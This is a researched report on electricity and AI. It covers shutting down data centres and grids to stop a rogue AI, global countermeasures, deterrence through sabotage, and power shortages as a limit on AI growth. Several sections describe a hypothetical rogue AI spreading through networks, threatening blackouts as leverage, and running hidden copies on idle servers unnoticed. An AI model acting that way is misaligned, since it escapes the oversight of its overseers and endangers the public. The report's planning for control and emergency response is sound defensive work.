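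The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

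Participants found that the right response depended almost entirely on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. Doing both would be very hard, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruled out the right response in the second. They identified some measures that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

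They also thought the country was badly prepared. They did not know which systems to disconnect first, whether the government could arrange this with the companies that owned them, or how much disconnecting them would harm the public. They wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, backup systems for essentials such as food, finance and health care, secure communications, and a detailed plan written before any crisis. Their ideas for striking back at the AI ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which could damage the grid.

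Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That is weak evidence about a real crisis, because the designers had decided that the AI would already be everywhere. The finding about attribution is more convincing because it does not depend on how far the AI has spread, and officials would face the same problem after any large cyberattack of unknown origin.

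### Does a fragile grid protect people?

At present, a fragile grid probably does more to make people vulnerable to AI than to protect them from it. Most leading AI systems have backup power and can run in another region, while most people have no backup power and can't readily move elsewhere.

People have some protection as long as AI depends on the grid. An AI that blacked out an entire continent would soon lose much of its own computing, along with the factories and repair crews it needed. It would have less reason to avoid causing a regional blackout if it ran somewhere else, and it could threaten one to back up its demands. An AI with its own power supply and robots to maintain it could cause a wider blackout, because it would lose little if the public grid collapsed.

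The balance therefore depends on where the AI runs, how long each side can manage without the grid, and who controls fuel and repairs. Governments can improve people's position without making the AI's supply much more secure. Petermann and colleagues suggest that waterworks, hospitals and food warehouses should be able to generate their own power and run independently of the grid. If they could, a blackout would kill fewer people whatever its cause, and an AI that threatened to cause one would have less leverage.

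## Cutting the power on purpose to stop an AI

The staff of a data centre can switch it off within minutes. A government could order utilities to disconnect hundreds of data centres, but most would keep running on their own generators. Blacking out a region would harm its residents well before it stopped most of the computers, and nobody can cut the power everywhere. A deliberate cut is therefore most useful early, while the AI runs at a few known sites and their operators are willing to act.

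| Reach | Who could order it | Speed | What backup power does | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | Its owner, or officials in some emergencies | Minutes | Nothing, if staff shut it down too | Loss of the services that run there |
| Many data centres | Grid operators and governments | Minutes to hours | Keeps many sites running for one to three days | Small at first, then failures in payments, health care and other services |
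| A regional grid | Grid operators and governments | Minutes to cut, half a day or more to restore | Same as above | Deaths within days |
| The whole world | No single authority | Unknown | Depends on the measure | Possibly catastrophic |

### Switching off one data centre

Large data centres usually have emergency switches for fires and electrical accidents. To stop an AI, staff would have to shut down the batteries and generators as well as the grid supply, because otherwise the backup power would start as designed. A government acting against the owner's wishes would need to send in people who understood the building's electrical system. Some local building codes let officials disconnect a property that poses an immediate danger to life, but these powers were meant for physical hazards such as fires and bad wiring rather than for dangerous software.

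The harm from cutting power to a data center depends on what else runs there. If the site only trains models, its owner loses money and some progress. If it also hosts hospital records or processes bank payments, the cut may shut those services down too, and officials often do not know which services run where.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts emergency measures into three classes by their effect on infrastructure. Class 0 measures affect at most a single facility. Class 1 measures restrict groups of data centres, networks or robots, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, such as power, over a wide area. Gruetzemacher thinks that, without much more regulation, only AI developers are likely to be able to stop a hostile AI while Class 0 measures are still enough. He also expects that few emergencies would call for closing just two or three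 data centres, because an AI that has spread beyond one has probably spread to many.

Switching off a single site is cheap and fast, but it does nothing about copies of the AI at other sites.

### Ordering utilities to disconnect many data centres

Texas has an unusually explicit law on disconnecting large customers, *S.B. No. 6*, which the governor signed in June 2025. When power is short and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it can tell utilities to make large customers start their backup generators or reduce their load. If the shortage gets bad enough for load shedding, utilities can disconnect these customers along with everyone else. According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the load-shedding rule applies to non-critical customers that connect to high-voltage lines after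 31 December 2025. Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* explains that utilities must have the equipment to cut these customers off before connecting them.

Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* notes that people call this remote disconnection a "kill switch". Its purpose is to protect households from outages by making large customers share the burden of a shortage, according to a committee analysis from the Texas Legislature, and has nothing to do with dangerous AI.

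Regulators have since applied similar conditions to individual sites. Utility Dive reports that, in an order on an AI data centre next to a wind farm, they said ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice of a disconnection "when practicable", though the site's operator can volunteer to respond within ten minutes. The developer, Crusoe, had argued that taking the entire site offline was disproportionate. Data centres that fail to stay connected through brief disturbances may also have to disconnect until they can, under state rules described in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*.

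Utilities and governments elsewhere have similar powers. Hydro-Québec can make cryptocurrency miners cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year, and Kazakhstan's state grid company has cut off miners during shortages. European Union rules require grid operators to have procedures for manually disconnecting customers in an emergency. Chinese authorities ration electricity to industry when supplies run low, and in August 2022 Sichuan province ordered most of its factories to stop for six days, then extended the order. In the United States, once the president has declared a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can issue orders to protect the grid that last up to 15 days at a time.

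These rules were written for grid emergencies, so they fit an AI emergency poorly. The federal power covers threats to the electricity supply, so it might apply to an AI attacking the grid but not clearly to one quietly stealing money or designing a pathogen. In Texas, the order to use backup or cut load requires a shortage, but an AI emergency could come when the grid has plenty of spare power. An hour's notice is reasonable for a business that has to shut down equipment safely, but it is far too long if the equipment is running a hostile AI.

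Backup power is the larger problem. When a data centre switches to its diesel generators, it stops drawing power from the grid, which is all a grid operator needs, but its computers keep running. An order meant to stop an AI would also have to ban backup and on-site generation, and someone would have to check each site.

Disconnecting many sites at once could also push the grid's voltage too high, as happened when data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid in July 2026. A planned disconnection of that size would be safer in stages, while power plants reduce their output, so it might take an hour or more.

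*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists three measures that mention loss of control over AI: California's Senate Bill 53, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Senate. All three would have AI developers assess and reduce the danger. The disconnection rules instead apply to electricity customers, and an official in an emergency might find that neither set of rules gave clear authority to cut off a data centre.

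### Energy regulation as a safety lever

Some people want to close that gap by writing AI safety into electricity regulation. In the forum post *Ulrik Horn's Shortform*, the grid specialist Horn argues that governments could require kill switches at data centres to protect the grid, and that armed forces already care enough about the grid to want access to the switches. Electricity rules attract little public attention, which Horn considers an advantage over prominent AI laws.

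Horn also says that electricity makes up about a quarter of a data centre's costs. The share is probably much smaller for AI. At $60 a megawatt-hour, a campus that drew a gigawatt all year would pay about $530 million for power, or $2.6 billion over five years, while building and equipping it might cost $50 billion. Companies could easily pay more for electricity with fewer conditions. A regulator's leverage comes mainly from the years a company may have to wait for a grid connection.

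Advocates of this approach would start by collecting information before a very large data centre is connected to the grid. The utility could require the owner to state whether it will train or run leading AI models, who its main customers are, which essential services share the building and how the site can be shut down. Inspectors would check the answers, and owners who passed could get faster connections or better terms. Owners would also have to tell regulators about later changes, such as a big increase in backup power. An AI safety or security agency, rather than the grid company, would judge whether a model was safe.

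Some Texas rules, written for other reasons, could help officials cut power to an AI. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* describes draft rules that would make customers disclose backup generators that can supply at least half their demand. A rule that the Texas Secretary of State published in April 2026 covers large customers that set up next to an existing power plant. Under it, ERCOT has 120 days to study each proposal, and regulators then have 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions. Regulators could add a safety condition through that process without a new agency.

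The information would probably be more useful than the ability to cut the power. It would tell officials which sites matter and what else would fail if they closed them, which would help even if they never closed any. But it would miss AI that ran abroad, on small computers or on electricity from a private plant. Governments could also misuse the authority to shut sites down, for example by threatening to disconnect a company whose services they disliked. Rules that pass with little public attention are easier to abuse, and an official who first tried to use an authority that few people had heard of would meet more resistance.

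### Shutting down a regional grid

Grid operators can disconnect customers on their own authority when the grid is in danger. In February 2021, operators in Texas cut off about 10,500 megawatts of demand at the peak, and California utilities regularly switch off lines to prevent wildfires. But blacking out a whole region to stop an AI would be a political decision, and few operators would do it without an order from the top of government.

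Cutting the power would cause the long blackout described in the previous section, with people losing water and medical care while many data centres ran on diesel. The blackout would have to last days to exhaust that fuel and stop the computers. The government would also lose the phones and computers it needed to find out what the AI was doing.

Gruetzemacher puts cutting the power among the Class 2 measures. These would almost certainly be catastrophic and could harm billions of people if applied widely enough. He would reserve them for cases where people were about to lose control of their future, and would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest level. He doubts that anyone could get such evidence quickly.

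A simple calculation shows how strong the evidence would have to be. Let C be the harm a blackout would do, L the harm the AI would do if nobody stopped it, and s the chance that the blackout would stop it. If p is the probability that the AI really is about to do that harm, cutting the power reduces the expected harm only when

p > C ÷ (s × L)

Suppose a blackout would kill 1,000 people and the AI would kill a million. If the blackout were certain to work, a 0.1% chance that the threat was real would justify it. If the blackout had only a 2% chance of working, the chance that the threat was real would have to be at least 5%. Gruetzemacher suggests a simpler threshold, with governments using each class of measure once the incident's damage roughly equals the damage the measure would do. This threshold leaves out the chance that the measure fails, which is high for a regional blackout because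 of backup power and copies of the AI elsewhere.

### Global measures

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against a rogue AI that had spread around the globe and was about to cause a catastrophe. He examines three options but leaves out cutting power to data centres, because it is too local, and strikes on power or computing infrastructure, because they would be hard to carry out globally.

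The first is to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

This would be worth doing only if the pulse damaged enough equipment, the United States had enough suitable weapons, the attack harmed the AI more than it harmed humanity, and other nuclear powers did not retaliate against what looked like a first strike. Vermeer thinks a global attack may be extremely unlikely to meet all these conditions. Buildings weaken the pulse, and nobody can find out how much damage it would do without trying it. He says that if authorities knew where the AI's computers were, they might do better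 to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region.

The second option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. The internet has no central switch, and it has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer considers two methods. Interfering with the systems that direct traffic would need control over organisations in several countries, and physically disconnecting the busiest links would slow traffic without stopping it. Either method would disrupt finance, public safety and the control of infrastructure. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

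The third is to fight the AI with specialised software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would break into computers, modify themselves to survive there and take up computing power the AI would otherwise use, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. He thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still speculative. A hunter with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control. Its main advantage would be legitimate access to whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take whatever computers it could get. The hunter would lose that advantage if the government cut power to those data centres, so officials would have to choose between the hunter and the power cut, or at least keep some sites running.

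Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. He calls the analysis preliminary, since he looked only at measures one country could take quickly and did not estimate how likely each was to succeed. He also assumes the AI can keep running without human maintainers, which no AI could do in December 2026. A pulse that wrecked the grid would harm an AI more if it still needed repair crews, but the harm to people would be the same.

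### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Governments might also threaten to attack each other's AI projects, hoping they never have to carry out the threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI data company Scale AI.

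The argument starts from the fear that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would let one country dominate the others. Rivals would face disaster whether the leading country kept control of its AI or lost it, so any that saw this coming would have good reason to sabotage the project first. They would begin with espionage and covert interference and move on to open attacks if those failed. If every government expects sabotage, none gains much by racing ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this situation already exists, because large AI projects are easy to damage. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses and by building data centres away from cities.

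The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other after being attacked. Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, doubt the comparison. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a government might not know how close a rival was to superintelligence, or might convince itself of a danger that did not exist. Under MAIM, countries would also have to strike first, which could start the war it is meant to prevent. And sabotage might not work, since a country that expected it could protect its computers or spread them out.

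Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have replied that deterrence does not need perfect information. Governments spy on each other constantly, and a project involving huge data centres and thousands of people is hard to hide. They propose treating it as a warning sign when AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves with little human involvement. They also argue that nuclear deterrence worked despite uncertainty about where each side would draw the line, and that the alternatives to MAIM are no safer.

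Satellites can find a gigawatt data center campus, but damaging its power supply delays an AI project only until engineers repair it or move the work. Outside of war, grid sabotage has mostly caused outages of hours or days. A government would have to attack repeatedly to hold back a well-funded rival for long, and each attack would raise the risk of war. The threat of sabotage might still encourage negotiations, because even a delay of a few weeks would matter to a country that was only slightly ahead.

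Mueller has since helped to propose an alternative. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States focus on avoiding disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

### Would people act in time?

All these options depend on somebody deciding to use them. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay by one MIRI author who does not speak for the whole institute, argues that by default nobody will. It calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, meaning one that is physically possible but that people have no realistic prospect of carrying out.

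The first reason is trust. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good trading software. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows the software blindly and makes far more trades. If the software is better than human traders, the second firm makes more money. Careful companies therefore lose business to careless ones, and people get used to acting on advice they do not understand. People will probably have put the most capable AI in charge of important systems before anyone has reason to fear it.

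Dependence on AI makes the decision to cut the power harder. If a hospital uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100, going back to the old way would let 100 more people die each week. The better the AI gets, the more harm a shutdown would do. People may also fail to recognise the danger, because no clear boundary separates safe systems from dangerous ones, and some respected expert will always be willing to say that the next step is fine.

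Even people who see the danger would have to persuade others. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered switching off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would endanger lives and cost tens of millions of dollars, and President Hoover settled for asking people to dim their lights for one minute. A shutdown to stop an AI would last much longer, and many people would not believe in the threat. If it needed 30 governments, each with an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all of them would agree only

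0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

of the time.

The Edison story is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody thought they would die if the lights stayed on. People accept very disruptive measures when they believe they are in danger. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools, borders and much of the economy within a few weeks, often copying one another. Governments also cut off the internet in parts of their own countries many times a year, usually over protests or conflicts, without seeking global agreement. But the lockdowns came after people had begun to die, and a few weeks may be too slow to stop a fast-moving AI. The essay's point about dependence holds up best, because companies keep adding AI to systems that then become hard to run without it.

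### Preparing a shutdown in advance

People who want shutdown plans accept much of this and conclude that the hard decisions should be made before an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for emergency protocols, as did participants in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise.

Gruetzemacher offers the most complete outline. For accidents, such as many AI systems triggering one another faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when their readings leave the safe range. If an AI circuit breaker failed or someone tampered with it, the system should stay disconnected. Companies and governments could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty,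 so that nobody would have to persuade others to shut the AI down during an emergency.

Responding to a hostile AI calls for deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until investigators are confident it has worked. Officials would agree beforehand on who can authorise each step. Gruetzemacher expects this to be politically much harder than installing circuit breakers, because it needs approval at the national security level. He also wants every large power plant and grid to have a physical shutdown control that nobody can override through a computer, and a rule that two people must be present to restart it. He thinks this kind of engineering is politically easier and could begin immediately. But an intruder or a disloyal employee could use the controls to cause a blackout.

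A plan also has to cover the return of power, when an AI whose computers were shut off may start running again. Investigators would need to find and delete its copies before then, and the longer they took, the more people the shutdown would harm. The surest method would be to leave the equipment off for good or replace it, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do this unless the damage had been close to existential.

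He therefore emphasizes making shutdowns less deadly. Reserves of food and medicine and more reliable local power would reduce deaths in a blackout, so leaders would be more willing to order one. In the earlier calculation, this lowers C. If preparations cut the deaths from a blackout from 1,000 to 100, officials would need to be only 0.5% sure of the threat, rather than 5%. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI might be less inclined to attempt a takeover if it expected people to go through with a shutdown. That is speculative, since the same expectation could lead a patient AI to prepare for longer.

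Plans answer the MIRI essay's points about delay and disagreement better than its point about trust, because officials who rely on an AI and see nothing wrong with it will not start even a well-written procedure. Regular drills might help a little. If companies switched off their AI systems for a few hours each year, they would find out what they could no longer do without them, and could fix some of those dependencies while the stakes were low. The essay says that the groundwork for coordinated action has to begin now, so it and Gruetzemacher call for similar preparations, though the essay is much more pessimistic about whether governments will make them.

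## Electricity as a limit on the growth of AI

A shortage of electricity is delaying new AI data centres, especially in the United States, but AI still improved quickly in 2026. The shortage affects only sites still waiting for a connection. In late 2025, for example, two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the city's utility could not yet serve them, while older ones nearby ran normally.

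### How much power AI uses

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, and expects about 950 in 2030. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres took about 1.7%. Spread over the year, their average draw was

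485,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 55 GW

AI accounted for only part of data centres' electricity use. But consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

The American share is much larger. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Its central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. The team, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, multiplied shipments of servers and chips by the power each one draws, then added cooling. They assumed that the grid would supply whatever the equipment needed, so the projection is of demand, which the grid may not be able to meet. Data centres use only about half of the grid capacity they reserve, so 649 TWh would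 require about 148 gigawatts of connections.

Individual projects are growing faster than the total. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) explains that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year and could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The largest US power plant can produce about 7 gigawatts.

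### Where projects get stuck

The waits for grid connections, turbines and power plants in this table come mostly from *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| What a project needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Grid connection for a very large site | Often until about 2030; up to seven years in northern Virginia |
| Large gas turbine | Three to four years, up from about 18 months |
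| New gas power plant for the grid | At least four years, and up to six for the most efficient kind |
| Newly trained electrician | Four to five years |
| On-site power plant | One to two years |

A company that wants a grid connection applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines, substations and power plants can handle the extra load and then builds whatever is missing. Connections are often delayed. A utility may promise 500 megawatts in 2027 and later change the date to 2029 because it cannot get transformers or high-voltage switches in time. Many of the projects waiting for a connection will never be built, since developers apply in several places at once. In late 2025, large customers in Texas had asked for more than 220 gigawatts, over two and a half times the highest demand the state's grid had ever met.

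Even a site with a good grid connection needs enough power plants to supply it. Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that the United States is adding about 15 gigawatts a year of dependable capacity, which is the capacity a grid can count on in its worst hours, and that spare capacity will run out in 2027. New solar farms add little dependable capacity once a region has many of them, because they all stop producing at the same time, and four-hour batteries don't help much with a shortage that lasts all night. In its capacity auction for 2027–28, PJM secured a reserve of 14.4%, about 6.5 gigawatts short of its 20% target.

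Gas plants could fill the gap, but turbine makers cannot keep up with orders, which rose by 70% in 2025 according to the IEA. Ontiveros and colleagues expect the country to add less than 10 gigawatts of gas capacity in each of 2026 and 2027. Since 2020, developers in the PJM region have also abandoned about 24 gigawatts of power projects that had signed connection agreements, largely because they could not get permits, parts or loans.

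Local opposition to data centres has also grown, with residents objecting to noise, water use, air pollution and higher bills. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor's finding that data centres contributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026. Some American towns and counties have passed moratoria on new data centres, and opponents have sued, arguing that the bans are unconstitutional. Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in 2021. The country's regulator allowed new connections again in December 2025, but required new data centres to bring enough generation or storage to match their own demand.

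The shortage of electricians is harder to measure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 81,000 openings for electricians a year until 2034, and an apprentice takes four or five years to qualify. AI companies can outbid other employers, so much of the delay probably falls on housing, factories and utilities. Delays at the utilities also slow the AI companies, which need utility crews to finish their grid connections.

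### Chips waiting for power

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his problem was now a shortage of powered buildings to put chips in, rather than a shortage of chips. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (October 2026) described allegations that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some of the sites meant for them were not ready and had no electricity. Sunil (2026), in *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*, puts the value of the unused servers at $5 billion.

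At roughly $4 million a rack, $5 billion of idle chips amounts to about 1,250 racks, which would draw around 160 megawatts. That is a small share of the world's computing. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle alone has more than six times as much, measured by power. The delay still costs a lot of money, because a chip in a warehouse loses value every time a better one comes out. A company that opens new buildings every month also normally holds some stock, so idle chips are better evidence of late power at particular sites than of a general halt.

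### Do companies buy their way round the shortage?

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said his company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. The IEA also thinks bottlenecks have made the fastest growth scenarios for the next few years less likely. On this view, power is a binding limit, since companies have the money and the customers and would be running more chips today if they had the electricity.

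The opposing case is that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. By the earlier estimate, a gigawatt campus would spend about $530 million a year on electricity, or roughly 5% of its total cost over five years. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt can bring Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year in revenue. Even at $10 billion a year, opening a year earlier would bring in as much as the campus spends on electricity in about 19 years. A company with that much to gain would be willing to pay two or three times the normal price for power that arrives sooner.

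Companies are doing this mainly with on-site plants. Microsoft signed up for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site capacity in part of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Ontiveros and colleagues expect such plants to supply well over half of new US data centres from 2028. They say the turbine shortage was far easier to get round than many people had feared, because buyers turned to smaller engines, fuel cells and new manufacturers. The IEA is more doubtful that on-site plants will be faster for the industry as a whole.

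Two other workarounds need less new equipment. First, data centres can stop using power when the grid is short. Ostrovsky reports that the US grid could find room for another 76 gigawatts of data centres if they cut their yearly consumption by just 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours of full shutdown. This is possible because utilities build for a few hours of extreme demand and have spare capacity the rest of the time. Second, developers can split a training run between sites. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run that would use spare capacity at 23 existing gas plants, with data centres nearby and a 4,800-kilometre fibre network connecting them.

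China has surplus electricity but is short of advanced chips, partly because of American export controls. Its electricity use grew by about 500 TWh in 2025, slightly more than all the world's data centres consumed. If power were the main limit on AI, China should have the largest computing sites. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. China's surplus power would matter much more if its factories could make enough good chips.

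The United States may run into the chip limit too. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. A sudden supply of cheap power would therefore speed up construction somewhat, but companies would then have to wait for memory.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the view that electricity is a binding limit. The availability of power determines where companies build and often when, and in 2026 it probably kept total computing below what they wanted. Companies can relieve much of the shortage by spending more, but not immediately, and a two-year shortage matters when the size of the largest site doubles in less than a year.

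### Doubts about the forecasts

Some sceptics think the expected demand for electricity may not appear. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) describes the stock market's valuations of AI companies as crazy, and predicts that the building boom will fade and that language models will use only a modest amount of electricity. Others warn that utilities may build plants and lines for data centres that never open or cannot pay their bills, leaving households to cover the cost.

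The forecasts have often disagreed. The IEA's 2025 report used a broadly similar method to the Berkeley study but put US data centres at about 430 TWh in 2030, a third below the Berkeley figure. Recent forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 are as much as half the size of earlier ones, though expected revenue has risen because each chip is more powerful and more expensive. The Berkeley figure for 2030 would also rise by about 20% if servers that answer users' requests were busier and drew more power when idle than the team assumed.

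There could be a shortage of electricity in 2027 and a glut in 2030. If the sceptics are right about 2030, electricity will stop limiting AI because companies will have less money to spend on chips, and the growth of AI will slow anyway.

### Progress in 2026

If electricity were already holding AI back severely, progress should have slowed in 2026. Two measures suggest that it did not.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies started training models to reason. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter. The best score had therefore risen by about 20 points in a year, compared with about 14 a year on the earlier trend.

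The other measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any further training. For a text of N pieces it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published this figure for 13 of the company's models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

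This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that a METR note of 5 December also treats Epoch's index as still following its trend, so November's record may not mark a lasting change of pace.

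Still, neither measure shows a slowdown, which rules out the strong claim that a shortage of electricity had already stalled AI by late 2026. Progress might nevertheless have been even faster with more power.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests an explanation of the loss data in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity it already had. If so, part of the acceleration was a one-time gain. OpenAI would need many more chips, and the electricity to run them, to repeat it, so electricity would become more important next year.

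### Why a watt buys more each year

The amount of useful training a company can do depends on three things:

effective computing = power × calculations per watt × efficiency of the training method

Epoch AI finds that the amount of computing chips do per watt improves by about 40% a year. Its figures for the largest sites are consistent with this. Their computing capacity has doubled every seven months and their power every ten. Capacity therefore grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year and power by about 2.3, so computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.4.

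In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 per year. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the figure is only a rough guide.

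With these rates, it is possible to estimate how much a power shortage would delay a tenfold increase in effective computing.

| Growth in power | Growth in effective computing | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 5.3 times a year | About 17 months |
| Rises by 50% a year | 4.0 times a year | About 20 months |
| Stops completely | 2.7 times a year | About 28 months |

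Even a complete freeze would add less than a year, as long as companies could keep replacing old chips with better ones. They could also waste less power. Nvidia, which profits from selling more efficient equipment, claims that as little as 60% of the power a data centre consumes goes to AI work, and that failures and restarts take another 10% (Cawley, 2026, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*).

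The table probably understates the delay, because researchers need computing to find better methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Halving the computing available for research would cut the rate of progress to about 73% of its previous level (0.5^0.45). A company could make up for this with about 1.8 times as much research labour. AI systems increasingly provide that labour, but they also need computing. Tadepalli argues that more research computing accounts for over half of a recent acceleration at Anthropic that METR had attributed mostly to AI. If that is right, a power shortage would slow software progress more than METR's estimate implies.

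Some algorithmic improvements also work well only in very large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this would hold back an AI that tried to improve itself without more computing power, but guesses that the effect is small.

### What a shortage would change in a takeover

A power shortage would mainly delay an AI capable of a takeover. By the rough figures above, the delay would be a few months for a moderate shortage and perhaps a year or somewhat more for a severe one. That would give safety research useful extra time on Cotra's forecast, in which self-sufficient AI probably arrives within ten years. On Lee's forecast, which has a median of fifty years, the delay would hardly matter, because robots and factories take much longer to build than data centres.

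Electricity shortages also change where AI runs. Companies that cannot get a grid connection build their own power plants, often in places with plenty of gas and easy permits. Grid operators cannot cut off power to these sites. Companies may also divide their computing among more sites or move some of it abroad. These changes make it harder for one government to shut an AI down, although most of the new sites still depend on gas pipelines that need people to run them.

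The number of copies of a model that can run at once depends more directly on power. Suppose a 14-kilowatt server runs 28 copies, or one per half kilowatt. A gigawatt then supports about two million copies, and half a gigawatt supports one million. But if the energy needed for a given task keeps falling tenfold a year, as the IEA says it has in recent years, half a gigawatt would support ten million copies of an equally capable model a year later. A power shortage therefore limits how many copies can run at a given time, but that limit would rise as long as efficiency kept improving.

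A rogue AI might not need new power. Smith and colleagues at Berkeley assume that servers answering users' requests run at about 20% of their computing capacity on average. That would leave room for extra copies of the AI on machines that already have electricity, if it could use them without their owners noticing. If everyone died suddenly, the chips now stored in warehouses until they can be connected to power would be spare parts for any small site that still had electricity.
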